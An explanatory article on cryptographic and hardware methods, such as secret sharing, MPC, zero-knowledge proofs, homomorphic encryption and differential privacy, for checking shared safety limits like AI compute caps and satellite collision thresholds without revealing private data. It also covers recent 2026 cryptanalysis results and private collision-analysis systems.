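# Verifying that AI systems meet joint safety limits without revealing private objectives

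## The problem and the tools

Organisations sometimes agree on a safety limit that applies to all of them together. Rival AI developers might cap the total computing power they use for training. Satellite operators might set a minimum distance between any two of their spacecraft, and the owners of autonomous agents that share a market or an airspace might set a margin that the agents must keep between them. Each party wants evidence that the limit holds but has reasons to keep its own figures private. A rival could infer a product plan from a training budget or a mission from an orbit. It could also infer a bargaining position from an agent's private objective, which is what the agent is trying to achieve, including its costs and preferences. Methods for producing this evidence without revealing the figures come from cryptography, secure hardware and arms-control inspection.

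In symbols, parties 1 to $n$ hold private inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. They have agreed on a public function $g$ and a public bound $c$, and they must show that

$$g(x_1, \dots, x_n) \le c.$$

For a compute cap, $x_i$ is the amount of computing party $i$ has used and $g$ is the sum. For a minimum distance, $x_i$ is a planned path, $g$ is minus the smallest distance between any two paths, and $c$ is minus the agreed margin. These limits are joint because no party can check them from its own data alone. A developer that has used 40 units under a cap of 100 cannot tell whether the others have used 50 or 500.

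Parties can sometimes avoid the joint computation by splitting the limit into quotas. If three developers accept quotas of 45, 35 and 20, each only has to show that it stayed within its own. But the quotas roughly reveal what each developer plans, and a developer that needs more can't use what another leaves unused. Limits on the distance between moving objects are even harder to split, since each operator would need a corridor that nobody else may enter.

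### What a convincing check needs

Five requirements have to hold before anyone should believe the answer:

1. The limit is a function that a computer can evaluate. "Total training compute" becomes one only after the parties settle which operations count, at what numerical precision and over what period. "The agents shall not endanger one another" is not one yet.
2. The inputs stay private: nobody learns more about $x_i$ than the answer itself implies.
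3. The computation is correct, so that the answer really is $g$ of the inputs the parties supplied.
4. The inputs are truthful. The 40 that a developer enters matches what its machines did.
5. Coverage is complete. The parties have declared everything that counts toward the limit, including the data centre that its owner has never mentioned to anyone.

Cryptography helps mainly with privacy and correct computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, explains that a suitable system can certify that an output came from running a given program on a given input. It can even certify that the program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. A trustworthy source is therefore a proxy for true data. For a compute cap, that source would be a meter on a chip, an electricity bill or an inspector's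 visit. Cryptography helps even less with coverage, because a proof about three declared figures can be flawless even if a fourth was never declared.

### Prying and cheating

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of misbehaving party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn about the others from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also break the protocol by sending wrong values, stopping halfway or coordinating with accomplices. Protecting against malicious parties takes more computation and communication, so a claim that a protocol is "secure" means little unless it specifies which kind of party the protocol protects against.

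The usual standard for security is a comparison with an imaginary accountant whom everyone trusts. Each party privately gives its input to the accountant, who computes $g$ and announces the answer. A protocol is secure if it lets a party achieve nothing more than it could with the accountant. Even a protocol that meets this definition perfectly lets a party lie about its own input and draw conclusions from the answer, since it could do both with the accountant.

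### Three developers and a cap of 100

Suppose developers A, B and C have used 40, 35 and 20 units against a cap of 100. They do all their arithmetic modulo 1009, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1009, so 1010 counts as 1 and −1 as 1008. Each developer splits its total into three random-looking numbers, called shares. For example, A draws 613 and 271 at random, then calculates the third share, 165, so that the three add up to 1049, which is 40 modulo 1009. Each developer keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.

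| Owner of the total | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Pieces add up to (mod 1009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 613 | 271 | 165 | 40 |
| B | 88 | 702 | 254 | 35 |
| C | 947 | 530 | 561 | 20 |
| Column sum (mod 1009) | 639 | 494 | 980 | 95 |

Each developer adds up the column it holds and publishes the result. The published numbers, 639, 494 and 980, add up to 2113. This equals 95 modulo 1009, which is within the cap.

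This method is called additive secret sharing. Of A's total, B saw only the piece 271, which A drew at random without regard to the total. If B and C pool their pieces before anyone publishes a column sum, every value of A's total still looks equally possible to them, even with unlimited computing power, so the secrecy doesn't depend on any mathematical conjecture. But anyone who gathers all the pieces of a total can add them up. In many deployments, the data owners hand their pieces to two or three outside servers, and secrecy then depends on those servers not colluding. Secure aggregation, which lets phones reveal the sum of their updates to a shared AI model without revealing any individual update, builds on the same arithmetic.

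Cheating is easy in this version. If C had used 60 units, it could enter 989, the remainder that stands for −20, and the published sum would be 55 instead of 135. C could also enter its honest total and then publish a wrong column sum. A common defense against a wrong column sum is a secret checksum. Each developer holds a piece of a random key that none of them knows, and a piece of the product of that key and each shared value. Anyone who alters a value must also alter its checksum to match, which requires guessing the key. With a modulus of 1009, a guess succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so real systems use far larger moduli. The checksum doesn't detect a false input such as 989, so the developers also need a separate proof that each input lies in an allowed range.

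Publishing 95 also reveals more than whether the cap holds. To learn only that, the developers keep their column sums of 639, 494 and 980 private and continue computing with them, since they are valid pieces of 95. A subtracts its piece from 100, and B and C subtract theirs from 0. The results, 470, 515 and 29, are pieces of the headroom $d = 100 - 95 = 5$. If the developers had exceeded the cap by 10, $d$ would be −10, which appears as 999.

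Doubling $d$ distinguishes the two cases. Twice 5 is 10, which is even. Twice 999 is 1998, and subtracting 1009 leaves 989, which is odd because 1009 is odd. So as long as the overshoot stays below about half the modulus, the cap holds exactly when the last binary digit of $2d$ modulo 1009 is 0. Each developer can double its own piece without communicating with anyone.

The developers now need the last binary digit of $2d$ without revealing $2d$ itself. They jointly draw a random mask $r$ between 0 and 1008, so that they hold pieces of each of its binary digits but nobody knows $r$. Then they open $2d + r$. If $r$ is 777, they all see 787, which tells them nothing about $2d$ because $r$ is random. The last digit of $2d$ is the last digit of this opened number, flipped once if $r$ is odd and flipped again if the addition wrapped round, which it did if the opened number is smaller than $r$.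 Here 787 and $r$ are both odd and the addition did not wrap, so $2d$ is even. The developers compute both corrections on the pieces of $r$'s digits and open only the final digit. It is 0, which shows that the cap holds without revealing the 95 to anyone.

Those corrections require multiplying shared values, and while each party can add on its own, multiplication takes a round of messages. One standard method uses up a triple that the parties prepared earlier, consisting of pieces of two random numbers $u$ and $v$ and of their product $w$. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they open $x-u$ and $y-v$, which the random numbers mask completely, and each computes its piece of the product from the identity

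$$xy = w + (x-u)v + (y-v)u + (x-u)(y-v).$$

With addition and multiplication, the parties can evaluate any function a computer can. Secure multi-party computation, or MPC, is the general name for protocols that let parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982 with the example of two millionaires who want to find out which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. The amount of work depends mostly on how many multiplications $g$ contains. A sum and one comparison take very little, while predicting where two aircraft will be in ten minutes takes a good deal more.

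With additive sharing, the computation stalls if one developer goes offline. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme avoids this by making the secret the value of a curve at zero. To share the secret 40, A picks a random slope, say 500, and gives out points on the line $f(z) = 40 + 500z$. Modulo 1009, the three developers receive $f(1) = 540$, $f(2) = 31$ and $f(3) = 531$. Any two points determine the line and hence the secret $f(0)$. For example, the first two give $2 \times 540 - 31 = 1049$, which is 40 modulo 1009. A single point reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret lies on some line through that point. With a polynomial of degree $t$ in place of a line, any $t+1$ holders can recover the secret and any $t$ learn nothing.

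But two developers who collude can now reconstruct the third's total. Multiplication also requires more shares, because the product of two polynomials of degree $t$ has degree $2t$, and recovering it takes $2t+1$ points. This is why such protocols need an "honest majority". If fewer than half the parties pool their shares to learn others' secrets, the group can still safely compute any function on Shamir shares without relying on a hard mathematical problem, though guarding against parties who actively cheat takes extra checks. When all but one party may collude, MPC is still possible, but it needs public-key cryptography, and nothing can then stop a party from quitting as soon as it alone has seen the answer.

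### Commitments and proofs

So far, nothing stops a developer from entering 20 in the joint check and showing its auditor 60. A commitment prevents this by fixing the value in a short string that doesn't reveal it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists the two properties a commitment needs: the string must reveal nothing about the value (hiding), and its maker must be unable to open it later to a different value (binding).

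The easiest way to commit to a value is to publish its cryptographic hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that anyone can compute from the value but that nobody knows how to reverse. However, a hash alone doesn't hide a value that someone can guess. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts an episode from November 2026 in which Charles Hoskinson, who knew of an unpublished cryptography paper, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known. Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having two AI models guess every plausible wording and hashing each guess. A compute total has far fewer possibilities than a paper title. If it is a whole number between 0 and 100, any laptop can find it in at most 101 tries. To prevent this, the developer can hash the number together with a long random string, which it reveals only when it opens the commitment.

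Another widely used form, the Pedersen commitment, is $g^x h^r$, where $x$ is the value, $r$ is random, and $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group, commonly the points of an elliptic curve. Multiplying three such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the three values, so the developers could open the combined commitment to 95 without opening the individual ones. The random $r$ hides $x$ from anyone, no matter how much computing power they have. Binding is weaker because it holds only while nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent $x$ given $g$ and $g^x$.

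A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment, because it lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. Balan and colleagues give three conditions: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), no prover can convince the verifier of a false one (soundness), and the exchange reveals only that the statement is true. In practice, soundness allows a negligible chance of error and often holds only against provers with limited computing power. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is also short, quick to check and non-interactive, so a developer can post it once for any number of verifiers. Some of these systems need a trusted set-up, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers. Whoever keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so rivals would normally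 run the set-up as an MPC. Allen and colleagues point out that blockchain companies often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but hide nothing.

A prover has to know the secret data, and no developer knows all three totals, so none of them can prove alone that the sum is below the joint limit of 100. Each can prove a statement about its own committed number, such as that it lies between 0 and 100 or that it equals the number in the auditor's file. The joint statement then has to come from MPC or from combining the commitments. The proving overhead, which is the compute needed to prove a computation divided by the compute needed to run it, hardly matters for a range check on one number but is the main obstacle for proofs about neural networks.

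### Encrypted computation and sealed chips

Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data while they stay encrypted. The developers encrypt 40, 35 and 20 under one public key, and a server that cannot read any of them combines the ciphertexts into an encryption of their sum, 95. Simple schemes can only add. Fully homomorphic schemes can evaluate any function, but far more slowly than on unencrypted data. Craig Gentry built the first one in 2009. Their security usually depends on the difficulty of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret list of numbers from many linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong. The cryptographer Nigel Smart's note *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* points out that most of the encryption and signature schemes that the US standards institute NIST has chosen to withstand quantum computers depend on the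 same problem.

This kind of encryption hides the inputs from the server but not from whoever holds the decryption key, who could decrypt the 40 as easily as the 95. Parties to a joint limit would therefore split the key among themselves by secret sharing, which again requires assuming that enough of them refuse to collude. They would also need separate evidence that the server evaluated the right function.

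Hardware offers a much faster route. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a chip built to keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner. The developers could write a ten-line program that adds three numbers and compares the sum with 100, and load it into an enclave. The chip then issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. Each developer checks the attestation, then sends its total in encrypted form. The arithmetic runs at nearly normal speed, and the enclave protects both the privacy of the totals and the correctness of the computation. But everyone has to trust that the chip maker designed the enclave well and keeps no copy of its keys, and that the machine's owner cannot break in physically. Researchers have broken into several commercial designs this way.

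### What the answer gives away

Even the imaginary accountant has to announce the sum, which can reveal private figures. With two parties, each can always work out the other's figure. If A and B learn that they used 75 units together, A subtracts its own 40 and gets B's 35. With three, A learns only that B and C used 55 between them, but B and C can work out A's 40 if they share their figures. Publishing sums for overlapping groups can also reveal a single developer's figure. If a sum of 95 for all three developers and a sum of 75 for A and B are published a week apart, anyone can subtract to get C's 20.

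A yes-or-no answer reveals much less, but repeated answers add up. If only A and B share the cap of 100, and A can run the check as often as it likes with any total, A can work out B's total. Suppose A enters 50, 75, 62, 68, 65 and 66 in turn, and the answers are yes, no, yes, no, yes and no. Since 65 fits under the cap with B's total and 66 does not, B's total must be 35. A has found one value out of 101 in six checks, even though every check worked correctly. An honest A also learns something, but more slowly, as its real total rises from quarter to quarter. When the hidden input is a flight plan or an agent's objective, there are more possibilities, but the method of attack is the same.

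Some defences are procedural: the parties commit to their inputs before the check, run it on fixed dates and refuse repeats. The mathematical defence is differential privacy, which bounds what a published result can reveal about any one contributor by adding random noise. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two sets of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one party's contribution, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

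$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(x') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, changing one party's input can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The guarantee holds against everyone who sees the result and doesn't depend on any computational problem being hard, but someone has to add the noise honestly.

Differential privacy adds too much noise for a small group of developers. If each developer's total can be anywhere from 0 to 100, the standard method for $\varepsilon = 1$ adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to a sum that the parties want to compare with 100. The same method has little effect on a sum over a million phones. Differential privacy therefore suits limits with many small contributors, while a cap shared by three large ones must rely on procedural rules and a single bit of output.

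### Hardness assumptions after October 2026

Differential privacy and secret sharing with an honest majority need no unproved mathematics, but the other cryptographic tools do. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that basically no problem has been proved hard in the way cryptography requires. Cryptographers rely instead on problems that nobody has yet found a way to solve. Such assumptions have been wrong before. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes two schemes that got far in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography and were broken on ordinary computers in 2022. One of them, the signature scheme Rainbow, took an average of 53 hours to break on a laptop at its lowest security level.

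In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much larger belief of the same kind. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of three-part logical conditions. The hypothesis was that solving it takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, with a computer-checked proof.

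The refutation bears on some of the assumptions behind the tools, though nobody has publicly shown that it weakens them at the key sizes in use. Anyone can rewrite the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem, but doing so adds a variable for nearly every intermediate step. For a modern hash function, that means tens of thousands of variables to find 256 unknown bits, and a method that takes subexponential time in that number of variables can easily be slower than trying all $2^{256}$ possibilities. The refutation helps an attacker only if someone finds an encoding with not many more variables than the key has bits.

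Cryptographers found such encodings within weeks. A group in Bochum that includes Akshima and Eike Kiltz used the refutation to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves over $b$-bit prime fields in time $2^{O(b/(\log b)^{1/4})}$, according to kjfriedo's Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Until then, the best general methods took exponential time, about $2^{128}$ operations for the common 256-bit curve P-256. The new formula comes without a concrete operation count for P-256. For $b = 256$, the divisor $(\log b)^{1/4}$ is only about 1.7, and the constant inside the $O$ could be several times larger, which would erase the gain.

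New subexponential algorithms also appeared in autumn 2026 for lattice problems, the family that includes LWE. The usual schemes save space with structured versions called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in which the equations repeat a pattern. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a paper he prompted ChatGPT to write, applies the 3-SAT technique to Ring-LWE, but finds the constants so large that there is no concrete point at which the attack would overtake older ones. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) instead solves structured LWE by sampling lattice points at random, in time $2^{O(n/\ln\ln n)}$, where the divisor $\ln\ln n$ is only about 1.9 at $n = 1000$.

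On 30 November Anthropic published a larger theoretical advance, a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, roughly $n^{\log n}$. It is unrelated to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although news coverage has tended to conflate the two. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that using the algorithm against even the smallest versions of NIST's lattice standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, and reports no improvement against unstructured lattices. Aaronson also sees no imminent danger, but he no longer counts Ring-LWE and Module-LWE as hard for quantum computers, and he expects the field to fall back on plain LWE, which has larger keys. Homomorphic encryption may be more at risk than the NIST standards. CIRG notes that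 the speed-up applies as the size of each structured block grows, whereas NIST's schemes keep the block at 256 and add more blocks. Most homomorphic schemes gain security by enlarging the block.

The more pressing worry is about elliptic curves. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to quantum-resistant cryptography, citing "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, says the affected systems are those based on elliptic curves, not RSA. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that the discoveries are unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) found no public record, as of 5 December, of anyone breaking an encryption system in use.

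Many of these tools use elliptic curves. Pedersen commitments and many zkSNARKs rely on them, and Intel's enclaves sign their attestations with the curve P-256. Even secret sharing is indirectly vulnerable, because the pieces travel over encrypted connections. An eavesdropper who recorded all the pieces and later broke the encryption could add them up to recover the secret.

A future break harms secrecy and soundness differently. If 256-bit curves are broken in 2030, nobody can forge the answer to a check that the verifiers completed in 2027, but anyone who stored the ciphertexts from 2027 can read them. That favours tools such as the Pedersen commitment, which hides its contents unconditionally and relies on a conjecture only for binding, except where the commitment must stay unopened for years. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems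 so that engineers can replace any one of them quickly. Rivals who share a limit would benefit from agreeing on the replacement procedure at the outset, because a party that later comes under suspicion could use a dispute over the new scheme to delay the check.

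## Satellite operators compute collision risk without sharing orbits

In February 2009 the American satellite Iridium 33 and the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided and broke into more than 1,800 pieces larger than 10 centimetres and thousands of smaller ones. Ground-based tracking had predicted a miss. Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions* reports that data from instruments on even one of the satellites would have shown otherwise. But operators keep precise orbits secret. Companies fear that rivals could use the data to work out what their satellites can do, and governments fear that an enemy could use it to aim an anti-satellite weapon.

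The operators' joint limit is an agreed maximum probability that a given pair of satellites will collide, commonly 1 in 10,000. When a pair exceeds it, one satellite should move. Cryptographers have worked since 2010 on ways for two operators to calculate this probability together without showing each other their orbits.

### From two orbits to one probability

Each operator supplies its satellite's predicted position, its velocity, its radius and a covariance matrix, a 3×3 table that describes how far the satellite may be from the predicted position and in which directions. Satellites in low orbit usually pass each other so fast that both move in practically straight lines during the encounter. Suh, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis*, set out the standard calculation:

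1. Take both satellites at their moment of closest approach, and subtract one position and velocity from the other.
2. Add the two radii to get $R$, and add the two covariance matrices. One object now carries all the size and the other all the uncertainty.
3. Project everything onto the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity. Whether the satellites touch depends only on how far apart they are in this plane.
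4. Add up the probability that the uncertain object lies within $R$ of the other.

If $m$ is the predicted miss in that plane and $\Sigma$ the projected 2×2 covariance matrix, the last step is the integral

$$P = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{|\Sigma|}} \int_{\lVert x-m\rVert \le R} e^{-\frac{1}{2}x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x}\,dx.$$

*Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data* (Lage, Hörmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a test case with a combined radius of 5 metres and an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 50 metres along one axis and 25 along the other. If the predicted paths cross exactly, the collision probability is about 1 in 100. A predicted miss of 100 metres along the wider axis lowers it to about 1 in 740, and the same miss along the narrower axis to about 1 in 280,000.

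Poor data can also hide a collision. Suppose the two satellites are still heading straight for each other, but the operators know the orbits only to within 1,000 and 500 metres. The formula then gives a collision probability of 1 in 40,000, which is under the threshold, so neither operator moves its satellite. Relying on public tracking creates roughly this problem. A US Space Force squadron tracks more than 40,000 objects and sends operators automatic warnings three times a day, but Lage and colleagues point out that outside observers don't know which manoeuvres an operator has planned, which they consider the largest source of error.

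### Why the arithmetic is slow

The calculation takes milliseconds on an ordinary computer. It takes far longer under MPC, on secret-shared numbers.

Much of the difficulty comes from the range of the numbers. A satellite's coordinates can be millions of metres, while the collision probability may be 0.000003. Programs handle this range with floating-point numbers, which store the leading digits and an exponent separately. To add two of them, a computer compares the exponents and shifts one set of digits until the two line up. Parties who hold only secret shares of the numbers have to do this without learning either exponent or the size of the shift. This makes addition one of the main bottlenecks, although it takes almost no work for secret-shared whole numbers.

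Division, square roots and exponentials are harder still, because the parties must build them from additions and multiplications. *Hybrid Model of Fixed and Floating Point Numbers in Secure Multiparty Computations* (Krips and Willemson, 2014) made some of these functions up to 18 times faster by treating the leading digits as a fixed-point number, whose decimal point never moves.

The integral is also hard to compute privately. An ordinary program takes small steps where the curve is steep and large ones where it is flat, and stops once the result is accurate enough. A private program cannot do this because its step sizes and stopping point would depend on data that nobody may see, so it has to take the same fixed steps for every pair of satellites. Even with coarse steps, one of the more accurate methods that Lage and colleagues tried evaluates the function at 480 points.

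### From DARPA to ShareSat

In 2010 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams of cryptographers to develop MPC protocols for satellite data. Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, built the floating-point operations described above and used them to run a complete collision analysis. They worked in Sharemind, an MPC system from the Estonian company Cybernetica, in which operators secret-share their data among three servers. Sharemind's usual protocols assume that the servers are semi-honest and that their hosts do not collude.

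In the RAND Corporation report *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing*, Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi (2014) examined whether the operators could do without outside servers. They counted the operations in a standard collision formula and estimated how long existing protocols would take to perform them. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016) then built a system for two operators that uses no outside servers, described in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*.

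Part of their system uses garbled circuits, a technique invented by Andrew Yao. One operator writes this part of the calculation as a circuit of simple gates that act on single bits, and encrypts every gate's table of possible outputs. The other operator receives one key for each input bit. With these keys it can decrypt exactly one row of each gate's table, which contains the key for the next gate. It evaluates the whole circuit this way without learning which bits the keys stand for. For the rest of the calculation, the operators secret-share individual bits.

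With only two participants, operators no longer have to worry about outside servers colluding. Hemenway and colleagues prove their protocol secure against a semi-honest partner and show how to add secret checksums to guard against one who cheats. The calculation took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. Scientific American reports that the protocols from the DARPA effort took 90 seconds and that nobody was using them in practice.

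Cybernetica returned to the problem in January 2024 with ShareSat, a project funded by the European Space Agency (ESA). ShareSat also runs on three Sharemind servers, but it starts from the operators' full trajectory files, so it must also find the moment of closest approach. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) reports that the complete workflow takes about seven minutes for each close approach.

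Trajectory files list a satellite's position at intervals (one minute in Varkel's data), and ShareSat has to estimate the positions in between. The first version drew a straight line between neighbouring points. Varkel tested this by deleting known points and reconstructing them on the secret-shared data, and found an average error of 15 kilometres. A curve through four neighbouring points reduced the error to 22 metres, and a curve through six reduced it to 3 centimetres, which is within ESA's one-metre requirement. Each six-point estimate takes about 16 milliseconds, nine times as long as a straight line. A file of 663 points needs 863 estimates, which take about 13 seconds of the seven minutes. Varkel did not test how the remaining error affects the final probability.

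### Encrypting the orbits

Two groups have tried homomorphic encryption instead. Lage and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), used CKKS, a scheme that works on real numbers. The two operators split the decryption key between them.

In one version, they prepared encrypted tables of function values in advance, so the server only had to add the right entries. This took about 0.2 seconds, but it works only if the server can find the right table for uncertainties it cannot read, and they did not build that step.

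In the other version, the server calculated the function itself. Every multiplication adds noise to a ciphertext, and with the chosen settings the server could do only ten multiplications before it had to run a slow refreshing step. Evaluating the function at a single point took 449 seconds, with an error of about 0.0008%. The integral needs hundreds of points. CKKS can process many of them in parallel, but this adds further error.

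*Privacy-Preserving Collision-Risk Assessment for LEO Satellites*, by Lage, Hörmann and colleagues, sets a target error of about 0.000001%, the level at which established formulas agree with one another. That seems stricter than the decision requires, because an operator comparing a probability with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would rarely act differently over an error of even 1%. The running time is a more serious problem. Lage and colleagues say that operators need the result at least 24 hours before a possible collision and must repeat the calculation as orbits change. They conclude that no existing homomorphic scheme meets all their requirements.

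Suh and colleagues, at the University of Texas, avoid the integral. Two operators and a cloud server draw random positions from the combined uncertainty and count how many fall inside the collision disc. The method suits homomorphic encryption because it needs fewer complicated functions. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% would take around a million samples. The protocol assumes that all three participants are semi-honest.

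### Satellites that meet on purpose

Satellites that inspect, refuel or dock with one another cannot wait for computers on the ground, because a satellite in low orbit may be in contact with a ground station for only 12 to 20 minutes of a 90-minute orbit. In *The Final Security Frontier*, presented in June 2026, Brandon, Stillman and colleagues ran MPC on small computers of a radiation-tolerant type, connected by a link as slow as a basic satellite radio.

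Earlier systems hid satellites' positions, which anyone with a good radar can measure. Brandon and colleagues instead treat positions as public and hide the covariance matrix, from which a rival could work out how good a satellite's sensors are. This makes sense at close range, but for encounters days away, the most valuable secret is the planned manoeuvre, and hiding it requires hiding the future positions that depend on it.

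Their program calculates how one satellite should fire its thrusters to reach a target without hitting the other. It does not compute a collision probability. The team considered a standard probability integral but left it out because the precision it required made it too slow. Satellites at these distances update their course every 30 seconds to five minutes, so the calculation has to fit into that interval. It took 7.38 seconds against a semi-honest partner and 965 seconds against a malicious one. In the malicious case, a faster processor would not bring the calculation within the interval, because one satellite had to send 694 megabytes, which takes more than nine minutes over a 10-megabit link.

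A different task, in which three satellites combine their measurements of an object, took 0.28 seconds with semi-honest participants. With protection against one malicious satellite, it still took only 2.7 seconds, because an honest majority allows much faster protocols. Two operators who distrust each other can't use those protocols, since they can never have an honest majority.

| System | Who computes | Protects against | Time |
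|---|---|---|---|
| Hemenway and colleagues, 2016 | Two operators | Semi-honest partner; checksums can be added | A few minutes |
| DLR, without tables | Server, for two operators | Semi-honest server and partner | 449 s for one point of the integral |
| ShareSat, 2026 | Three servers | Semi-honest servers that do not collude | About 7 minutes |
| Brandon and colleagues, thruster control | Two satellites | Semi-honest partner | 7.38 s |
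| Brandon and colleagues, thruster control | Two satellites | Malicious partner | 965 s |

### Sixty million pairs

Checking a compute cap takes one sum, however many developers take part, but a collision limit has to be checked for every pair of satellites, and $n$ satellites form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Brandon and colleagues count more than 11,000 active satellites in March 2025, which makes about 60 million pairs. At seven minutes per pair, one set of ShareSat servers would need roughly 800 years to check them all once. One projection puts the number of satellites at 60,000 within the decade, which would make 30 times as many pairs.

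Some of these pairs need no privacy because one company owns both satellites. For the others, Lage and colleagues assume that operators first filter with public tracking data and run the private calculation only after a warning. One set of servers could then handle about 200 close approaches a day, and operators could add more sets. But the filter brings back the weakness that private data were supposed to remove. Public tracking predicted a miss in 2009, so a filter based on it might never have sent Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 to the private check. Operators can widen the filter to catch such cases, but then they have to run many more private calculations.

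The number of keys also grows quickly as operators join. Lage and colleagues want each pair of operators to share a separate key, so that one unreachable operator doesn't stop the others. Fifty operators would need 1,225 keys. The three-server design avoids this growth, but all its users depend on the same three hosts.

### Why operators do without it

No operator is publicly known to use private collision analysis routinely. In October 2025, Cybernetica was advertising for a collision-avoidance service willing to build ShareSat into its platform (Cybernetica, 2025). The company had tested ShareSat only in a laboratory and did not plan to sell it as a separate service. The programme of the 2026 International Astronautical Congress listed a student talk on the interpolation method (Varkel, Veskus and Valdma, 2026).

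Speed no longer explains this, since seven minutes is a short time when the deadline is a day before the encounter. A more likely reason is that operators already have an alternative. According to Scientific American, the four largest satellite communications companies gave their orbital data to Analytical Graphics, which compared them and warned members of danger. A clearing house like this can read all the data, so it can use the precise data for filtering too. At a millisecond per pair, a single processor could check 60 million pairs in 17 hours. Staff at the clearing house can also notice that a member's file looks wrong and phone to ask about it, which is not possible with three servers that cannot read the file.

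Its weakness is that every member has to trust the same company with its data. Four commercial firms agreed on one, but the American and Chinese armed forces, which have the most to hide, seem unlikely to. Suh and colleagues cite the 2021 near-collisions between Starlink satellites and China's space station as an example of what mistrust can lead to. Private computation is most useful between parties like these, but they would still have to agree on the software and, for ShareSat, on who hosts the servers. Dan Bogdanov, Cybernetica's chief scientific officer, listed building international trust among the project's challenges, alongside the technical work.

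The benefit is also limited because most of the 40,000 tracked objects are debris or dead satellites, which have no operator to contribute better data. An operator that joins ShareSat still needs ordinary tracking to avoid them.

### False orbits and revealing warnings

As with a compute total, none of these systems checks whether a reported orbit is true. An operator could report a false position, or report the right position and exaggerate its uncertainty. In the earlier example, raising the uncertainties from 50 and 25 metres to 1,000 and 500 metres lowered the calculated risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 40,000.

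Still, an operator that conceals a collision course may lose its own satellite, while an AI developer that underreports its computing use under a cap runs no comparable risk. Satellite operators are more tempted to exaggerate the danger so that the other side uses its fuel to move out of the way. Radar can expose a reported position that is several kilometres off, but not a lie smaller than the radar's error. Private data are worth using only where they are more accurate than radar, so radar cannot detect small lies in the data that are worth using.

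A truthful answer also reveals information about orbits. ShareSat discloses the identities of the two objects, the probability of a collision and the time of closest approach. An operator that learns of a 1-in-100 risk, and knows where its own satellite will be then, can tell that the other satellite will probably be within about a hundred metres. Two such position estimates at known times are usually enough to calculate an approximate orbit, and the owner of a constellation with thousands of satellites could collect many more. An operator could also search for a hidden satellite by submitting orbits for satellites that don't exist. Accepting only encounters that public tracking has already flagged would prevent most of this, but the system would again depend on public data.

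Brandon and colleagues found a more direct leak in their own program. The manoeuvring satellite receives a thruster command and knows most of the inputs used to calculate it, so it can work backwards to the other satellite's covariance matrix. The protocol therefore adds random noise to the less significant digits of the command. An error of 1 to 5% is acceptable because some thrusters are no more accurate than that. But a satellite that runs the calculation many times from nearly the same position might average out the noise, and Brandon and colleagues leave the effect of repeated runs to future work.

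## Agents with private goals share one safety limit

Satellite operators hide their orbits and sensors, but everyone knows that they want to avoid collisions and save fuel during a close approach. Other autonomous agents may want to keep their objectives secret. For example, a delivery drone that pays heavily to keep its course reveals that its cargo is urgent. When the agents' combined plans would break a joint safety limit, some agents have to change their plans. The least disruptive way to divide these changes depends on how much each change would hinder each agent, which the agents want to keep private.

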